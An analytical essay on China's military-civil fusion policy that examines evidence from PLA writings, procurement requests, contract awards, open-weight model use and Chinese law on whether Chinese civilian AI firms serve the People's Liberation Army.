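# Military-civil fusion and the argument that Chinese civilian AI serves the People's Liberation Army

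## What military-civil fusion is and what the Chinese military wants from AI

Military-civil fusion (军民融合, or MCF) is China's policy of merging its civilian and defence economies so that they share technology, talent, facilities and capital. One of its main aims is to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, use what commercial companies and universities develop. American officials and analysts cite the policy as a reason to treat Chinese civilian AI as a military matter. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) called it a "key analytic driver" of the economic and technological competition between the United States and China.

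Those who argue that Chinese civilian AI serves the military say that China's leaders have set out to remove the barrier between the commercial and military sectors. AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so they conclude that progress by a Chinese AI company strengthens the Chinese military, and that the United States should slow that progress by restricting civilian firms as well as arms makers. Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024), in *Beyond Fusion*, asked how anyone can regulate dual-use technology when a rival "has systematically erased the boundaries between peaceful and military applications".

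The argument that Chinese civilian AI serves the PLA rests on three claims: that the PLA wants civilian AI, that it can get it, and that getting it makes the PLA much stronger. An army can want technology that it fails to obtain, or obtain software that changes little on the battlefield, yet people often treat the three claims as one. The claims also need different evidence. Military writings and requests to suppliers show what the PLA wants. Contracts, laws and the conduct of firms bear on whether it gets it. Judging how much stronger it becomes requires knowing how the systems perform in the field and how the PLA would have fared without civilian help, and outsiders can observe very little of either.

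### From defence conversion to national strategy

Civil-military integration, the general idea behind military-civil fusion, is not unique to China. *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021) defines it as combining a country's defence and civilian industries so that common technologies, manufacturing processes, people and facilities serve both. This can happen in a single factory that makes military and civilian goods, in a firm whose separate production lines share managers and equipment, or across a whole sector, such as shipbuilding, that draws on common research. According to *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms* (Lafferty, 2019), Chinese analysts have often taken the United States as their example.

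China's own version began by moving resources from the military to the civilian economy. When Deng Xiaoping called for civil-military integration (军民结合) from 1978, his priority was to build up a civilian economy that Mao's policies had devastated, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. Defence factories turned to civilian goods, a process called spin-off. Spin-on, the movement of civilian technology into military use, lagged far behind. Lafferty describes defence conversion as the only part of the programme with solid institutions behind it decades later, and Bitzinger and colleagues judge that the attempts at integration between the early 1980s and 2017 had little effect. The Deng years are a poor fit for the view of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, that every leader since Mao has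 had a programme to compel civilian support for the PLA and that the military always came first.

Fusion was meant to solve a problem within the defence sector. A handful of state-owned defence enterprises supplied most of the PLA's equipment and guarded their monopolies, while private companies had only a small part. Military institutions had their own budgets, management systems and technical standards, and Chinese writers describe them as "closed off" (封闭) from the rest of the country. Civilian and defence institutes could each receive grants to research the same technology without learning from each other.

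Several pressures made this separation more of a disadvantage. Chinese strategists concluded from the Gulf War of 1991 that technology decides modern wars. Innovation then moved out of the defence sector. According to an article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, which Lafferty quotes, defence science drove the technological revolutions of the twentieth century, but disruptive change now usually starts on the civilian side. Chinese leaders also believed that ruinous military spending had helped bring down the Soviet Union. They wanted a stronger army without a much larger defence budget, and sharing civilian resources offered a way to get one.

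Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, urged the country in 2007 to pursue "Military-Civil Fusion with Chinese characteristics". The new word changed little at first, partly because nobody was in charge. Guidance from 2010 spread responsibility for weapons research and production over at least 20 institutions, and the one government department devoted solely to integration ranked below the ministries it was supposed to coordinate. (Lafferty translates both Chinese terms as "civil-military integration", so the change of name is easy to miss in English.)

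At a meeting with PLA delegates during the annual parliamentary session in March 2015, Xi raised fusion to a national strategy and said it was moving from "initial" to "deep" integration. The Politburo ratified the decision a year later. On 22 January 2017 the Party announced a central commission for fusion, chaired by Xi and reporting directly to the Politburo. Three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee were named vice-chairmen. Provinces then set up their own commissions, each with an office for daily work.

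AI became part of the policy almost at once. The Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* records that the national AI plan of July 2017 named fusion as one of its six main tasks. The plan also listed command decisions and defence equipment as intended uses of AI. China's leaders had thus publicly made it national policy that civilian advances in AI should serve defence.

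### Why the term disappeared

*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (Martinson, 2026), an article for The Diplomat, traces how the term "military-civil fusion" has almost disappeared from Chinese state documents. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, which was also the last year it appeared in the government's annual work report. The five-year plan outlines of March 2021 and 13 March 2026 do not mention it. Shandong province gave fusion a whole section in its previous plan, but its next plan uses the term only in the name of a demonstration zone in Qingdao.

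Martinson reads this as concealment. He argues that Beijing kept the policy but stopped using the term because American officials had begun to base sanctions on it. His evidence is mostly institutional. The Party Charter, which outranks the plans, still listed fusion among seven national strategies after its revision in 2022. Official sources referred to the central commission's office as late as 2022, and Shandong's fusion office was still operating in 2025. An appendix to Guangdong's 2021 plan mentions a forthcoming five-year plan for "deep development" of fusion, which has not been published. In Qingdao, a civilian institute and the navy's submarine academy had founded a "Joint Laboratory for Maritime MCF". The laboratory dropped "MCF" from its name but continued its work on undersea surveillance.

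This is good evidence that Beijing did not abandon the policy. It is much weaker evidence of how vigorously officials pursue it, since an office can stay open without transferring much technology. Martinson infers from the Guangdong appendix that a secret national plan "almost certainly" exists. He also draws the wider lesson that silence in official documents proves nothing, which means the policy could be either growing or stagnating.

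Officials may also be mentioning military-civil fusion less partly because a broader slogan has replaced it. Tobin and colleagues, who likewise attribute the quieter language to American criticism, note that occasional mentions of fusion have returned since 2022, but that officials mostly call for an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" instead. Xi had already paired that phrase with fusion at the Party congress in October 2017, and a month later Party theorists described it as fusion's end goal.

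### Intelligentization

The PLA divides its modernization into mechanization, informatization and intelligentization (智能化), a sequence that Xi set out in 2020 together with the goal of a world-class military by mid-century. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), a RAND study of more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related publications, explains how each step creates the need for the next. Mechanization supplies modern ships, aircraft and vehicles in large numbers. Informatization fits them with sensors and networks, which produce more data than people can handle. Intelligentization uses AI to sort that data, speed up decisions and run some weapons automatically. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) shows that intelligentization entered doctrine when the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a text from China's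 National Defense University, made it the dominant model of future war.

Kania's (2017) CNAS report, *Battlefield Singularity*, gave an early account of this thinking in English, and its vocabulary is still influential. Kania wrote that PLA strategists believed they had come late to the information revolution and feared a second "generational gap" with the United States. Their fear grew after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. They held high-level seminars on the match and took it as proof that a machine could do the kind of planning that a commander does.

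Some PLA writers argued that if both sides use AI to choose and order their moves, the pace of combat could outrun human thought, which they called a "singularity" on the battlefield. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop", approving each action, to being "on the loop", supervising machines that act by themselves. Kania thought the PLA might accept this more readily than the US military, but she also saw reasons for doubt. PLA commanders tend to distrust subordinates and keep decisions at the top. This might make them eager to bypass junior officers with software, but it could equally make them reluctant to hand authority to a machine. She stressed that the PLA had no formal AI strategy and that its writers disagreed.

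Kania argued that the PLA would gain a structural advantage if China could move private-sector AI quickly into military use. But the PLA preferred to buy from the established defence industry, private companies struggled to meet military standards, and some were reluctant to cooperate. People who later used the argument have often cited the advantage without the condition.

### What PLA authors now write

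By the time of the RAND study, the discussion had become more technical, and much of it concerned the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA researchers publish on AI that detects radar jamming, sharpens underwater images, tracks ships and plans missile paths. One group has worked on identifying whether an approaching drone is scouting, attacking or acting as a decoy, which matters to a defender with few missiles to spare. Two authors from an air defence brigade describe a system that works like dispatching orders to drivers. Software issues a live list of targets, estimates what damage each available weapon could do, and assigns the strikes, with no weapon tied to a target in advance.

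Other articles cover war-gaming, swarms of drones that divide tasks among themselves, and combining information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace for commanders. Logistics is also a common topic, with articles on automated warehouses, forecasts of fuel demand, and programs that predict when equipment will fail.

The PLA has not put all of this into practice. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. For faster decision loops and cooperating machines, the applications that most worry outsiders, they found "only conceptual discussions" in PLA publications. However, they cite a January 2026 state television report in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology tested swarm software on real aircraft, with one operator controlling more than 200 drones.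 This was a demonstration by researchers, reported by a broadcaster with an incentive to flatter them, but it shows that the work has moved beyond theory. Secrecy also limits what a study of PLA publications can show, because the PLA has no reason to publish its best results.

PLA authors are also more open about difficulties than the official slogans suggest. They complain of too little real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. China has not fought a major war for decades, and synthetic data is only a partial substitute. They also worry that enemies could plant backdoors or feed false signals to their systems, and that commanders will settle into "information cocoons" and overlook whatever the software leaves out. Two of them wrote that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without lifting it. Such doubts are not new. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*,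 a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about the obstacles.

The PLA also worries about its officers, and uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or manage surprises. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) find in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future US-China Conflict* that PLA writers expect future war to demand more of human decision-makers. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) adds that PLA writings often treat AI as a way to make up for a lack of combat experience, which may hide weaknesses in training and in the services' ability to fight together. The officers' shortcomings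 therefore make the PLA want AI more, but also limit what it can gain from it.

### What the PLA has asked suppliers for

Requests for proposals, in which a buyer describes what it needs and invites bids, are better evidence of what the PLA will pay for than articles, which record what officers and researchers think. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET report, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

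The requests are often specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to detect submarines in sonar data, calculate satellite orbits, or predict political unrest from news and social media. One described a library of source material for deepfakes in at least ten languages. Many were for help with decisions, which Probasco and colleagues connect with the PLA's low trust in its own officers, much as Kania had done nine years earlier. Probasco and colleagues also noticed a persistent interest in countering American strengths at sea, underwater and in space.

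Most of the purchases had small budgets, many had deadlines of only three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the military was experimenting and building prototypes. They could not tell whether the projects produced anything that worked or whether units adopted the results.

The figure of 9,000 also depends on a broad definition of "AI-related" that includes data collection, virtual reality and smart manufacturing. The researchers chose to include requests for space or cyber software when the technique was unclear. They did not count requests by task, so the total does not show how much of the demand concerns combat. The report does not cite individual documents, because the originals are no longer online and the material is sensitive, so other researchers cannot check the examples.

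The PLA's requests for AI show that it wants what civilian firms make. It published them openly, sometimes with surprising detail about sensitive uses. Probasco and colleagues think it did so to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry, whose large state groups have struggled to develop the technology. Some requests named models from DeepSeek, a commercial Chinese AI company.

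Those firms' products suit some military tasks much better than others. Chinese companies already sell ordinary customers the tools for translation, face recognition at a base gate and warehouse automation. But a program that recognises a particular submarine, or flies a fighter against another fighter, has to learn from recordings that no commercial company has and that PLA researchers say they lack too. Kania made much the same distinction in 2017, when she expected machine translation and computer vision to transfer easily and other algorithms to need retraining on military data. For tasks of the second kind, the PLA can start from a civilian model but has to do the remaining work itself.

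## How Chinese civilian AI reaches the military

The PLA gets civilian AI in four main ways. It buys from companies under contract, pays universities for research, has contractors install models that anyone can download, and uses commercial machines adapted for it. Unlike a company that signs a PLA contract, the developer of a downloadable model or the maker of a robot sold on Amazon may never learn that the PLA uses its product.

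### Contracts

PLA award notices record who agreed to supply what the military had sought in its requests for proposals. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 for the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. Each notice lists the winner, and about three-quarters include the price.

The researchers counted 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract. They looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned enterprises won far more money.

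| Repeat winners | Number | Disclosed contract value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a maker of military electronics, had 90 contracts, the most of any state firm. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state firms or research institutions with defence ties. Private companies can wrongly appear to be the PLA's main source of AI if only the number of vendors is considered, or marginal if only the money is.

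McFaul and colleagues also found that vendors won 61% of the contracts for which the notices list them as bidders, while state firms won 63%. They take this as a sign that state firms face real competition. The evidence is weak because a notice lists at most the three most competitive bidders, so a small company that came fourth would not appear. The different kinds of firm may also have been bidding for different kinds of work.

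The leading nontraditional vendor was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system and another for decision support. It has close ties to iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company that helped develop China's first mass system for recognising and monitoring voices. iFlytek reportedly gave up its shares in the subsidiary in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the ultimate owners afterwards. Speech technology, iFlytek's civilian speciality, has clearly reached the PLA by contract, and it is one of the AI technologies that need the least change for military use.

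Other vendors are harder to call civilian. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, who had helped design the J-10 fighter, founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016. Two regional governments invested heavily in the company, which then sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a combat drone that the force has flown around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues treat Tengden as an example of what Beijing wants from fusion, and it is one of the first known companies outside the state sector to sell the PLA a complete weapons system. But it looks more like a new defence company than a civilian company drawn into military work. The researchers say many of the vendors "almost certainly" have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

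The dataset also covers only public notices, so it omits classified purchases, and outsiders cannot tell whether those go to the same sort of supplier. Like CSET's study of the PLA's requests, it defines "AI-related" broadly, counting even drones and hardware that could run AI. The researchers searched project titles for keywords that included "data", "server" and "simulation", although a language model also classified each notice and a person settled any disagreement. The disclosed prices total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. About $148 million of the disclosed total went to the more than 1,200 organisations that won a single contract, and the study did not examine who owns them.

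The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (the study gives 16%), and their disclosed value rose by 12.5%. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion policy brought in the new suppliers. Two-thirds of the vendors were founded after 2010, when Beijing was encouraging private companies to enter defence work, but Chinese technology companies in general also grew rapidly in those years.

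### Universities

The Seven Sons of National Defense, seven universities with close ties to the defence industry, won 114 contracts in the CSET dataset. One of them, Northwestern Polytechnical University, received almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm. Another, Harbin Engineering University, won a contract for a model that reassigns tasks within underwater drone swarms. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation with dozens of institutes, won 92 contracts. These institutions have worked for the military for decades, so their contracts are poor evidence that fusion has given it access to anything new.

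Universities under the Ministry of Education or local governments are a better test. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Some winners had few known links to defence. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates Chinese universities by the risk their military links pose. It had rated East China Normal University low risk, yet the university won five contracts. Beijing University of Technology, which the institute had not rated, won one for a prototype that helps unmanned swarms navigate together. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the institute rated 29 "high" or "very high" risk, gave 14 a lower rating and had not rated eight.

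These contracts are for applied work, and the laboratories that took them knew who was paying. They do not show how much of a university's ordinary research reaches the PLA, since a contract with one department is no evidence about other departments. The sums are small, although 36% of the contracts with research institutions list no price.

Academics also set up companies that bid for military work. According to Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the Peoples Liberation Army* (2024), a firm founded by a former president of Central South University had won seven of the nine military tenders it had bid for since 2020. Some of the tenders were for "Wisdom Rock", a security system that analyses the behaviour of personnel on military sites.

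Universities also buy civilian robots, servers and software for teaching and research, and some of them do weapons research. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) cites a Chinese journal on secrecy, which reported that more than 150 universities had credentials for classified weapons research by 2017. A company that sells equipment to one of these universities may not learn which project uses it.

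### Models that anyone can download

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) finds that most Chinese laboratories now release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A PLA unit that wants such a model does not need to approach its developer. It issues a tender, and a contractor known as an integrator downloads the model, installs it on the unit's own servers, connects it to the unit's data and adapts it to the task. The model can then run on a network without internet access, where its developer cannot see what it does.

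DeepSeek's models appear often in these tenders. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that asked for tools based on the models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. The PLA's procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, so these documents are a tiny part of its purchasing. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, the model family of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, but it could not verify all of the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025).

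The requested tasks range widely. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, compare images and analyse flight paths. Other requests were for DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles, support "psychological attack", or work with a cyber training range that could perform "intelligent penetration". One PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy freely, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

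IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises more recent examples from a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026). One PLA project called for model families from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to work on an internal network. Another called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. The PLA evidently does not depend on any single developer. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

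PLA experts disagree about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau report that a senior engineer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters publicly praised it and said his team was using it. But researchers at the army's artillery and air defence academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones and warned that its V3 model sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluators complained of small test samples and results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain.

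#### The case of 100 Trust

Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company with 266 employees, is one of the integrators. It may work on classified projects, and it builds its computing systems mainly with Huawei processors and AI chips. Cheung and Lau say it won one of the largest DeepSeek-related contracts, but that its defence contracts were all for AI hardware. Its main contribution may therefore be the machines that run DeepSeek.

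Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, gives two reasons why companies like this win. When the model is free, contractors compete on how quickly they can fit it to a customer's needs, and small private firms move faster than state groups. American chip restrictions have also pushed contractors towards Huawei's hardware, which Sun thinks makes them more dependent on the state and more eager to prove their loyalty through military work. The first reason follows from how open models work, but the second is about motives, and his evidence for it is mostly how 100 Trust advertises its domestic components.

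On 8 February 2026 the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that 100 Trust, one of the PLA's most prominent DeepSeek contractors, had submitted false documents in a bid, and banned it from all military procurement for a year. The false documents do not prove that the company's systems failed, but Sun reasonably concludes that the number of contracts is a poor measure of capability. Suppliers' performance figures deserve the same caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours, but this comparison does not measure the quality of the assessments.

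#### Use without the developer's help

A tender that names DeepSeek does not by itself show that DeepSeek works with the PLA. The same reasoning would implicate the American companies Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and hardly anyone would conclude that they had helped the Chinese military. The threat intelligence firm Recorded Future (2025) judges it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry have built intelligence tools on models from Meta (maker of the open-weight Llama family), OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and finds that military researchers trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

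Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support on servers in the United States. It told the House committees that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. If Airbnb can use Qwen without Alibaba's involvement, so can a PLA unit. Military use of an open model is therefore not evidence that its developer cooperated. Proving cooperation would require other evidence, such as a contract, payments, or engineers sent to help.

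The House committees offer one piece of evidence of that kind. They say that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another leading Chinese AI developer, several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the unit and the company, but they do not say what the visitors discussed. This is a more serious lead than even a large number of tenders that name a model, but it falls well short of showing that Zhipu does work for the PLA.

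Civilian progress can help the PLA even if the developers don't cooperate, because when a Chinese laboratory publishes a better model, the PLA's integrators can download it that day. McFaul and Bresnick argue that anything that slows China's leading commercial laboratories will also hold back the PLA, since those laboratories train the country's best models. But open release makes the benefit less specific to China, because foreign armed forces can download the same model and the PLA can download foreign ones. How much the PLA would lose if Chinese laboratories fell behind depends on how far their models surpass the best open alternatives, and on how much a better general model improves a particular military system. Neither can be determined from procurement notices.

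### Commercial robots with rifles

The PLA can also use commercial hardware without the manufacturer's agreement. Unitree Robotics, a Hangzhou company, had more than 60% of the world market for four-legged robots by 2023 and sells some of them on Amazon. In October 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers in an open letter pledging not to weaponise their machines and to review what customers intended to do with them.

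Two years later Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots carrying assault rifles in a joint exercise with Cambodian forces. In July 2025 a military training exercise at a vocational college in Chongqing used Unitree machines fitted with rifles and rocket launchers. Unitree responded in August that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made the modifications. Sun, whose article on the "hidden system" describes these events, believes Unitree's account is more or less true. McFaul and Bresnick have seen PLA procurement documents that specify Unitree robot dogs by name, but a reseller can fill such a request.

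Sun argues that the Chinese state steers companies like Unitree towards military use without giving orders. The industry ministry named Unitree a "Little Giant", a status that gives promising specialised firms tax relief, cheap finance and access to government buyers. Hangzhou named it one of the city's "six little dragons", together with DeepSeek. In the first nine months of 2025, Unitree received tax benefits worth about $10.6 million. It operates in a high-tech zone whose development office is also responsible for coordinating military-civil fusion.

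The next step in Sun's account is sales to universities. Nearly 30 Chinese universities bought Unitree products over five years, and research and education brought in 73.6% of the company's revenue from humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2025. The investigative firm Kharon found at least five customers on American or Canadian export control lists, two of them among the Seven Sons. Finally, in November 2025, the ministry made Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, a vice chair of a new national committee on standards for humanoid robots, alongside representatives of a CETC institute and several defence universities who also sit on the committee. Sun concludes that these incentives make militarisation "the default trajectory for every commercially successful firm in a strategic sector".

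Sun bases this broad claim on one company. Many governments subsidise robotics and AI firms, and Sun himself mentions the American research tax credit, small-business grants and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. He argues that Chinese support differs because it arrives automatically and early, while American agencies fund particular projects. But the American research tax credit is not tied to particular projects either. More importantly, a tax break gives a company no reason to serve the military unless the company must do military work to receive it, and Sun does not show that any of Unitree's benefits carried that condition. Testing his claim would require checking whether firms with "Little Giant" status are more likely to end up supplying the PLA than similar firms without it.

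The dates are also a problem for Sun's argument. The rifles appeared on television in 2024, before Hangzhou chose its "little dragons" in January 2025 and Wang joined the standards committee ten months later, so neither event can explain how the PLA got the robots. Sun expects military requirements to enter the committee's standards, but he gives no example of one that has.

University sales are the strongest part of his case. He concedes that companies everywhere sell to universities, but in 2017 the State Council directed Chinese universities to do more defence research and weapons development. Kharon found that North University of China, once known as an ordnance school, gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of a Unitree purchase in documents from December 2022. Two months earlier, Unitree had promised to review its customers' plans. A serious review would surely have started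 with a customer like this one, though the company may never have seen the university's paperwork.

Unitree's history therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Sun's: a Chinese company that sells capable robots on the open market can do little to keep them from the PLA, whatever it pledges. Much the same would be true of a foreign company whose robots Chinese buyers could order freely, but a Chinese company is more exposed because so many of its best domestic customers are universities that also work on weapons.

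## Whether companies are compelled and how well fusion works

American officials have often said that Chinese companies must hand over their technology to the PLA, a stronger claim than that the PLA buys or downloads civilian AI. In a Washington lecture, *Mike Pence, US-China Affairs* (2019), the then vice president said that "by law and presidential fiat" all companies in China, even foreign ones, "must share their technologies with the Chinese military". Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, told a Silicon Valley audience in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must do so "under penalty of law", as the Deccan Herald reported.

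Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, had already made a broader claim in *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy* (2018). He said that if China can access a technology and its officials think it useful to the military, the technology "will be made available for those purposes", regardless of any promises to the supplier. He also said that national law enshrines fusion, but his argument rests mainly on Beijing's policy and its readiness to break promises. Pence and Pompeo described a legal duty, which anyone can check against Chinese statutes.

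### What Chinese law requires

People who believe Chinese companies have a legal duty to help the PLA often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. It requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law covers military intelligence bodies, so a PLA intelligence unit could use it to demand help from an AI company. But intelligence work is much narrower than military research and procurement, and the law does not require companies to share their inventions with the PLA or develop weapons for it.

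Other laws are broader but vaguer. Article 11 of the National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens, companies and other organisations to safeguard national security, which the Party defines to include economic and technological security. The National Defence Law of 1997 provides for punishing anyone who refuses to perform "national defense obligations". Neither law mentions demands for technology, but an official could interpret either to cover them. In CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai conclude that no Chinese statute makes participation in fusion compulsory. They also correct the investor Peter Thiel, who said an amendment to China's constitution required all research to be shared with the PLA. The 2017 amendment was to the Party's charter, which binds only Party members and merely lists fusion among several strategies.

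China's national legislature put a fusion law on its agenda in March 2012 and had a draft by the autumn of 2018. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) reports that the government has still not published the draft. Chinese experts have complained that fusion's weak legal standing holds it back, which suggests that not every company has to take part. The attempt to write a law is not conclusive evidence of this, however, because the party-state often passes laws to formalise powers that it already uses.

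### Whether firms can refuse

Kania and Laskai treat the legal duty as one of four myths about fusion. Another is that Xi invented the policy, although he inherited it after decades of disappointing attempts. A third is that fusion has given China a clear and perhaps decisive advantage over the United States, a claim they consider unproven. The last is that nearly every Chinese enterprise takes part. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of private high-tech enterprises did any defence work, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1% in 2010.

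Kania and Laskai reject the claim of a legal duty, but they concede that the authorities could force a company to hand over its technology without any statute. A Chinese company cannot count on the courts to protect it or easily take its case to the press. They argue that the state seldom relies on this power to make fusion work. Central and local governments mostly offer money, facilities and contracts instead, and the state's coercive power had not brought many companies into military work.

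They also argue that companies can resist. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated, then supplied it on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank customer data for a credit-scoring scheme. These cases show that Chinese companies do not always obey officials immediately, but they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to the PLA, since none of the requests came from the military. The cases also predate the state's crackdown on large technology companies, in which the same regulator fined Didi about $1.2 billion in 2022. That fine may make companies less willing to resist future requests.

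Emily Weinstein, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, replied to this line of argument that Chinese firms cannot refuse. If the state wants something badly enough, the firm will have to provide it, and the lack of a specific statute makes little difference. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answers that coercion destroys the trust that cooperation needs. (Ding's case contains one legal error: a footnote denies that China has a national security law, although it passed one in 2015.)

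Weinstein and Ding largely answer different questions. Weinstein's point, which Kania and Laskai concede, is about a single demand from a determined state. Ding asks whether a military can build a lasting relationship with companies that fear it. A firm that expects to lose its inventions has reason to keep its best work away from military customers, or to stay out of defence altogether. Firms that can refuse may be easier to work with. Google, for example, withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, but went on seeking other Pentagon work.

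How well coercion works also depends on the technology. Kania and Laskai point out that most military systems have tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and no official can get a working fighter aircraft by threatening its makers. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that someone can copy in an afternoon, so coercion could work better for AI models than for most military technology. The military would still need engineers' cooperation each time it adapted the model or replaced it with a better one.

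Chinese law therefore does not oblige every firm to share its technology with the PLA. But a Chinese company cannot credibly promise a foreign supplier that it would refuse the PLA. This is close to Ford's concern, and it matters to anyone selling sensitive equipment to China. The PLA could obtain a particular technology this way, but Ford went too far in treating this as something that will happen to all of them. Adapting a civilian product for military use takes time, money and skilled people, and officials have to know that the product exists and want it enough to pursue it.

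### Why most companies stay out

Defence work is hard for private companies to enter, and the PLA would have little reason to make it so if it could simply command them. Obtaining the necessary licences can cost up to a million yuan (about $141,000) and take several years, according to Kania and Laskai. The rules they describe bar companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, from getting the licences needed to participate fully. That excludes many of China's leading technology firms unless officials make an exception. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to show that it was loyal enough for sensitive work.

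Commercial work is also often more profitable than military work, and a public connection with the PLA can damage a company's business abroad. Some large companies have nevertheless worked with the military or with defence groups. The search company Baidu set up a joint laboratory with the military electronics group CETC that reportedly worked on AI for command and control. Baidu and iFlytek also helped organise a machine-reading contest that was directed by the military's equipment department and intended for use in military intelligence. Neither case required compulsion. Companies seem to take on military projects selectively, when they see a benefit and think they can manage the risk.

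### Ding's comparison with the United States

In an April 2025 working paper, Ding compared how well China and the United States integrate their civilian and defence sectors. The comparison is useful because many claims about fusion assume that China does this more effectively. He measured four channels through which the sectors can help each other: research, technology and know-how, facilities, and finance. The overall American score was nearly three times China's.

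One figure behind the score is that fewer than 0.1% of China's private firms have a licence for defence work, while the comparable American share is about 1%. Ding also draws on a patent study by Raymond Wang, who counted how often defence patents cite civilian ones, a sign that military inventors are building on civilian work. Chinese defence patents cited about 2.9 civilian patents each, and American ones about 9.3.

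The share of all private firms is not very informative, because most firms in any country are shops, restaurants and small workshops that no army would want as weapons suppliers. The 2% estimate for high-tech enterprises is more useful, though still low. The number of licensed Chinese firms is also uncertain. Ding puts it at about 22,000, while Liao and Arostegui say that only about 2,000 civilian firms had approval as defence suppliers by 2019. Kania and Laskai cite around 1,000 private holders of one particular licence, for weapons research and production, in 2016. The counts probably refer to different licences as well as different years.

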